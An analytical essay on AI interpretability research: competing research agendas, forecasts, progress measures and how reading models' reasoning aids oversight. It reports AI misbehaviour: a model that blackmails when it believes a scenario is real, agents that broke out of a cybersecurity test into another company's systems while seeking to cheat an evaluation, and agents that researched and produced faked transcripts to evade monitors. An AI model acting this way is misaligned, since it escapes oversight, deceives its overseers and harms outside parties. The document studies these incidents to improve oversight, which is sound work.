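Lindsey points to new needs. Models' written reasoning may reveal less as they become more capable, so monitors need other evidence. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out why and explain it to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a future model's alignment, instead of discovering problems afterwards.

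The basic research that Anthropic kept is about how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations. Some of it describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, so it does not depend on decomposing the model fully. This research is narrower than the old programme, but it is still an attempt to understand models.

The two teams differ more in how they explore. According to Smith, Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two asking what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is before they found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to it. The practical question, whether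 holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak, came only after that. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can explore this freely partly because the group sees new models before almost anyone else.

### Useful tools without understanding

One commenter on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, defends open-ended science, arguing that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working out in advance how they will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would change before he invented it. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already prefer to work this way.

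*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how pragmatic teams evaluate their work. They compare interpretability with black-box methods that need fewer resources, and continue whatever work wins the comparison, even if it explains little. The essay recommends committing either to understanding models or to improving results. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example of failing at both, since no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

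The risk is real, but the choice is less stark than the essay suggests. A proxy task can measure understanding, as auditing games do. Verbalizers have also improved results in some audits, even though they explain little about how the model works.

The more serious worry is that a tool nobody understands could stop working without anyone noticing. This is also one of Gao's reasons for pursuing full understanding. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models thinking something as explicit as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss strategic deception.

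Something similar could have happened in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey's team found several steering vectors that stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead to blackmail. If the team had tried only one of these, it might have concluded that the model behaved well even when it believed the situation was real. Further exploration revealed the problem, but nobody can be sure how much is enough. Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning is another warning, because most of the methods they examined seemed to hide dangerous knowledge that developers might have thought was gone.

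### Would evidence from internals persuade anyone?

Even a correct reading of a model's internals might not lead to action. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that such evidence may not persuade decision-makers on its own. Executives or officials would have to trust a method few of them understand before withdrawing a valuable model, and anyone who wanted to keep the model running could call the reading a false alarm. Bad behaviour is much easier to show to people outside the field.

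Pragmatic researchers already hold each other to a similar standard. Smith, Nanda and colleagues regard an SAE feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested as weak evidence. They find it more convincing if steering with a vector for that awareness changes how often the model attempts blackmail. Anthropic's investigators likewise gave internal readings less weight than black-box evidence in the Claude Mythos 5 case.

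Interpretability can still help persuade people by showing investigators where to look for bad behaviour. This works if the model will misbehave in a situation investigators can create. A deceptively aligned model might wait for a situation they can't create, which would leave them with only internal evidence to show.

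## How fast is progress, and will it come in time?

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. Between 2022 and 2026, four results clearly counted as major advances, a little under one a year: toy models, sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and activation verbalizers. Surprises, another measure of the field's progress, were more frequent.

### Eleven surprises

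| Date | Finding | Expectation it upset | Published beforehand? | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues get toy networks to overlap features | Researchers could explain networks neuron by neuron | Partly | Mixed |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues find that neurons stay polysemantic without superposition | Training without superposition would give each neuron one meaning | Yes | Bad |
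| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues find abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work only on tiny models | Informally | Good |
| 2024 | Chanin and colleagues find that specific features absorb general ones | Bigger dictionaries would approach an ideal list of features | Yes | Bad |
| Early 2025 | Yin and Steinhardt find that other heads matter more for learning from examples | Induction heads do most of this work | Yes | Bad |
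| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's SAE probes lose to ordinary ones | SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts | No | Bad |
| March 2025 | Lindsey and colleagues find that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes | It would pick a rhyme at the end of the line | No | Good |
| October 2025 | Gurnee and colleagues find character counts along a curve | Each feature has its own direction | Yes | Mixed |
| October 2025 | Lindsey finds that Claude sometimes notices injected concepts | Models would need training to do this | No | Good |
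| May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn activations into readable text | The two models might develop a private code | No | Good |
| October–November 2026 | Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have one main job | Networks spread features across neurons | Yes | Good, if it holds |

Good and bad news are fairly evenly balanced, but the bad news is better documented. The news was bad in three of the five cases where researchers had published their expectation beforehand, and good in three of the four where they reported it along with the result. With so few cases, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, but there are ordinary reasons to expect it. Researchers tend to publish conjectures they hope are true, so a result that contradicts one is usually bad news. A team announcing a discovery also has some reason to describe it as unexpected.

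Hindsight affects which rows the table includes. A table made in 2022 would probably have included a method from David Bau's research group for editing a model's knowledge. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Nanda told Wiblin that the method seems to have drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. After someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower, an edited model would give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. The finding that a model can work out the consequences of a changed fact still stands, but the claim to have edited its knowledge didn't hold up. Some of the entries for 2026 may need similar corrections.

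Important findings can also be missing because they surprised nobody. In July 2025, Nanda said that unlearning research should be renamed "knowledge suppression". More than a year later, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide knowledge.

### Who gets noticed

Seven of the eleven findings come from Anthropic, including four of the five good surprises. The company has a large team and access to its own models, but it is also good at getting attention. In May 2024, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* that the company's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet relied on selected examples, left out earlier work on misleading interpretations, and appeared alongside a New York Times article that he thought Anthropic had arranged. He was beginning to suspect "safety washing", meaning research that makes a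 company look safer than it is.

Casper also pointed to a policy memo from the investment firm a16z that treated the black-box problem as solved. Commenters on his post blamed a16z rather than Anthropic, because Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly written that much remained to be done. Another commenter defended the paper itself, since independent researchers cannot find out whether a method scales to a large commercial model.

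In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring. If many people adopt a method at once, they will publish many results about it, whether or not it is the best available.

### Measuring speed in other ways

The size of the models studied is easy to measure but is a poor guide to recent progress. Researchers went from studying a transformer with 512 neurons in October 2023 to studying GPT-4 in June 2024, and Cammarata's team has since looked at neurons in models with trillions of weights, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. Once researchers were working on the world's most capable models, they had no larger ones to move to. Model size also never measured how much of a model they could explain.

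Human hours per explanation have fallen a lot. The circuit analysis of Chinchilla took months, while an attribution graph for Haiku takes one or two hours to understand. Only about a quarter of those graphs are satisfying, so each success takes more like four to eight hours if the failures take as long. Goodfire's agents now describe neurons with little human labour. These are explanations of very different things, though, and describing one neuron does not replace explaining a circuit.

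Training compute is a better candidate for a common measure. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth as much compute. He prefers this measure to the usual scores because the same increase in loss is worse when the loss is low. Going from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

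OpenAI's weight-sparse models would score between 0.1 and 1 per cent on the same yardstick, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The SAE for GPT-4 scored 10 per cent, but it covered only one point in the model and did not explain how any feature was computed. Leo Gao, who worked on both, supported the yardstick in a reply to Bushnaq and proposed also measuring how well researchers can explain the individual features. Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate SAEs.

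For the GPT-4 dictionaries, Gao and colleagues measured how quickly extra compute helped. If $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, the best reconstruction error was about

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

on a scale where 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. To halve the second term, the team would need $2^{1/0.084}$, or about 3,800, times as much compute. Even an SAE that used as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would have an error of about 0.15, if the curve held that far. This explains why better ideas have mattered more than bigger dictionaries.

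The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to 80,000 Hours, but the rate of major advances did not grow nearly as much. The newer advances deal with much larger models, so this does not mean that researchers have become less productive, but it does suggest that hiring alone won't produce several major advances a year.

All these measures leave out usefulness. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argue that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it is unclear whether anyone understands models better. A useful task at least lets us compare interpretability with other methods, and the results since 2025 are mixed. Ordinary probes usually beat SAE probes, but verbalizers helped auditing agents that had no training data.

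### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper gave probabilities for ten things it might contain. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them:

| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
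| Give a hand-picked example of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard cheap methods do | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs on the SAE's output | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, as well as other methods can | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
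| Detect unusual inputs by how badly the SAE reconstructs them | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Make edits that researchers had not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Everything that Casper thought likely happened, and nothing that he thought unlikely did. He scored the paper by giving it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and taking away $p$ points for each thing it did not do, where $p$ is his probability. The total is the number of successes minus the number he expected:

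$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed, but the score is weak evidence of that. If his probabilities were right and the seven unlikely items were independent, there was a 33 per cent chance that none would happen. His forecasts were very accurate, with an average squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time.

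Researchers had already published results like the three successes, while most of the other items would have required SAEs to compete with existing methods. Casper's prediction that the paper would make SAEs look promising without proving them useful was therefore quite accurate. DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes came ten months later.

Users of Manifold, a prediction market, also bet on whether researchers would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025, but its creator presumed that this was the answer and invited objections. The question was also demanding, because reaching eight required at least five of the seven harder items. So the result rules out rapid success on most of the list but not success on one or two items.

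### Nanda's odds

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had gone from seeing "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". His early optimism came partly from studying the weights of a small model he had trained to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The model had learned an unexpectedly elegant method based on waves. He thought researchers might be able to understand everything important in larger models too, but those turned out to be much messier.

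He did not put numbers on the change, and it need not make the field less valuable overall. In a made-up example, a 5 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 has an expected value of 5, while a 60 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10 has an expected value of 6. But if developers could rule out deception only with the larger benefit, their chance of doing so has fallen.

His evidence for the "medium" part included the auditing game of March 2025. The team with an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Later experiments suggested that the SAE had mostly helped people find incriminating documents, so the game was weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. The verbalizer cases of 2026 are stronger evidence and make the "high chance" look reasonable. But the forecast has no date or threshold, so nobody can score it the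 way Casper scored his own.

Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through". Researchers could test whether a method meets this threshold only if they knew which concepts the model was using. They know this for planted concepts but not in general.

Cammarata's findings are the main reason to think Nanda may have given up too much. If nearly all neurons are readable, the ambitious programme is more likely to succeed than it seemed in 2025. But Nanda did not think the findings changed the big picture.

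### Amodei's dates

In his essay, Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, the full "MRI", within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer aim was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the full MRI could come three to nine years after the systems for which it matters most.

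It is too early to judge the forecast for 2030 to 2035, but Anthropic's aim for 2027 is almost due. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and Anthropic would not meet the aim if the deadline were today. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark missed 42 per cent of the time, and Lindsey does not yet treat Anthropic's own tools as a primary line of defence.

The incidents of summer 2026 also showed a problem with the wording of the aim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task). Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so in that sense it had already detected them, but its testing had not led it to expect anything so severe. A scan that lists a model's faults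 without measuring their severity would be much less useful than a medical scan.

The 18-month horizon of Lindsey's team, counted from December 2026, runs until June 2028, so some of its work would arrive after the deadline even if it all succeeded. Detecting most problems in 2027 looks unlikely, but Anthropic could still meet a modest version of the aim, such as reliably detecting several common faults.

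### If advances arrived at random

Combining the counts of missing advances with a rate of progress gives a rough sense of scale. The field made four clear advances in the five years from 2022 to 2026, or 0.8 a year. Adding the four doubtful cases (adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), weight-sparse training, the Jacobian lens and readable neurons) makes eight, or 1.6 a year.

Suppose that advances arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of $r$ a year. The chance of at least $k$ advances in $t$ years is then

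$$P(N \geq k) = 1 - e^{-rt}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(rt)^i}{i!}$$

For three advances in two years at one a year, $rt = 2$ and the chance is $1 - e^{-2}(1 + 2 + 2)$, or 32 per cent. The same formula gives:

| Advances needed | One a year, two years | One a year, five years | Two a year, two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | 99% | 98% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 88% | 76% |
| At least 8 | 0.1% | 13% | 5% |

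This is an illustration, not a forecast. It is most useful for showing how much the chance of success in time depends on the number of advances needed. If the deadline is two years away, someone who thinks the field needs one more advance can be relaxed, but someone who thinks it needs eight would have to expect nearly four a year for an even chance.

The rate is very uncertain, because four advances in five years are statistically compatible with true rates from about 0.2 to 2 a year. The formula also assumes that every advance is one of those needed, but a major advance might not help with the goal in question. If the field averages one advance a year and only half of them help, the chance of at least three useful ones in two years falls from 32 to 8 per cent.

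Nor does the number needed stay fixed. In Anthropic's research update for July 2024, Chris Olah wrote that he would have described the field's key open problems differently a year earlier. He called his new list "The Next Five Hurdles". SAEs had made some progress on the old problem and brought new ones into view. If every advance reveals, on average, half of another that the field also needs, a list of three becomes

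$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6$$

and the chance of finishing it within five years, at one a year, falls from 88 to about 38 per cent. A single idea that solves several problems at once, as verbalizers partly did, would have the opposite effect.

### How long the field has

Some published dates for powerful AI leave the field very little time. The earliest dates Amodei gave for his "country of geniuses" are this year and next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a similar timetable in its scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario is one possible course of events and does not show how likely that timetable is.

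With one year left and one advance a year, the chance of at least one advance is 63 per cent and the chance of at least three is 8 per cent. AI may speed up interpretability research, but it could cancel that gain by speeding up the rest of AI research too. If AI doubles the rate of interpretability advances from one to two a year but halves the time left from four years to two, the chance of at least three advances stays at 76 per cent.

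Capabilities research may speed up more than interpretability, because much of it involves tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Interpretability has few tasks like that, because nobody knows the true features or hidden goals of a real model.

However, Amodei thinks each advance in interpretability improves the odds somewhat, so a tool that arrives a year after the forecast date for very capable AI could still help with the next generation of models. The tool would have to arrive before developers give their systems powers they cannot take back.

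### When written reasoning tells less

Reading a model's written reasoning has been the most useful way to find out why it acted, which has given interpretability more time to mature. Nanda told Wiblin that this was "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". He signed a position paper that urged developers not to make the reasoning impossible to monitor.

A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reaches an answer. In a study that Nanda worked on, models sometimes answered yes both when asked whether magnesium had a bigger atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse, and they wrote a plausible argument each time. Nanda thinks that requiring a complete record is too strict a standard for safety. He would ask instead whether a model can do something difficult, such as sabotaging code, without writing down anything that gives it away.

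The answer depends on how much a model can work out without writing, and that amount has grown. Lindsey's concern was based on two models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. A model that had a hidden plan could now carry out more of it silently, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence than it was a year ago, though this doesn't mean that either model is hiding plans.

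The summer's largest incident shows how valuable models' written reasoning is and how much investigators rely on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI later wrote that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running at the time.

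*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, along with messages the agents had exchanged. The agents had researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts. METR found small successful fakes in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. The main model involved was no longer available to METR, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access either.

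The lack of further advances was therefore only part of the problem in this case. Existing tools might have added little, because most techniques struggle with long, complex tasks like this one, according to Smith, Nanda and colleagues in 2025. But investigators could not try them without access to the model. A company that keeps the weights and activations from serious incidents could study them with today's tools, and with better ones later.

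As models' reasoning becomes less informative, interpretability becomes more valuable even at its present quality, because overseers learn less from reading the reasoning. Interpretability also has to do more on its own, so the field might improve every year and still leave overseers knowing less about their models.

### What could speed things up

AI agents do a growing share of interpretability work. Cammarata wants them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people could never manage, and Goodfire's agents have begun to do so. An OpenAI model also contributed to theory by producing the counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture.

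How much this helps depends on how much of the work the agents can speed up. If they make half of a project ten times faster, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. If they speed up 90 per cent of it by the same amount, it is 5.3 times as fast. Choosing good questions and checking the answers are likely to be the slow parts. Claude Opus 4.7 did little better than guessing when Anthropic asked it to rank similar features by their effect, using only the texts that activate them.

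Agents are more likely to help quickly where an experiment gives a clear score. For example, Goodfire could test its neuron descriptions by simulating a neuron and measuring how much of the model's performance was recovered. A score that measures understanding poorly would be dangerous, because thousands of agents could improve it without explaining the model any better. This happened on a small scale with the early verbalizers, whose scores rose while their text became garbled.

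Better access to models and their training data could help even without new methods. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, described how Goodfire had used them to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test targeted fixes. Few outside groups can do this with a leading commercial model, because companies keep their training data private.

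This may be starting to change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If Goodfire can study the most capable models and compare its tools with OpenAI's existing monitors, the field will learn sooner which methods work on those models.

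Goodfire's independence needs watching, though. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest could bring Goodfire more money, computing power and access, but it also gives Goodfire a reason to please the company it is assessing.

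The remaining option is to gain more time. Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use for interpretability work before building the most powerful systems. This depends on the leading companies slowing down, which competition among them makes difficult. At one advance a year, having four years instead of two would raise the chance of three advances from 32 to 76 per cent, the same increase as doubling the speed of the field.
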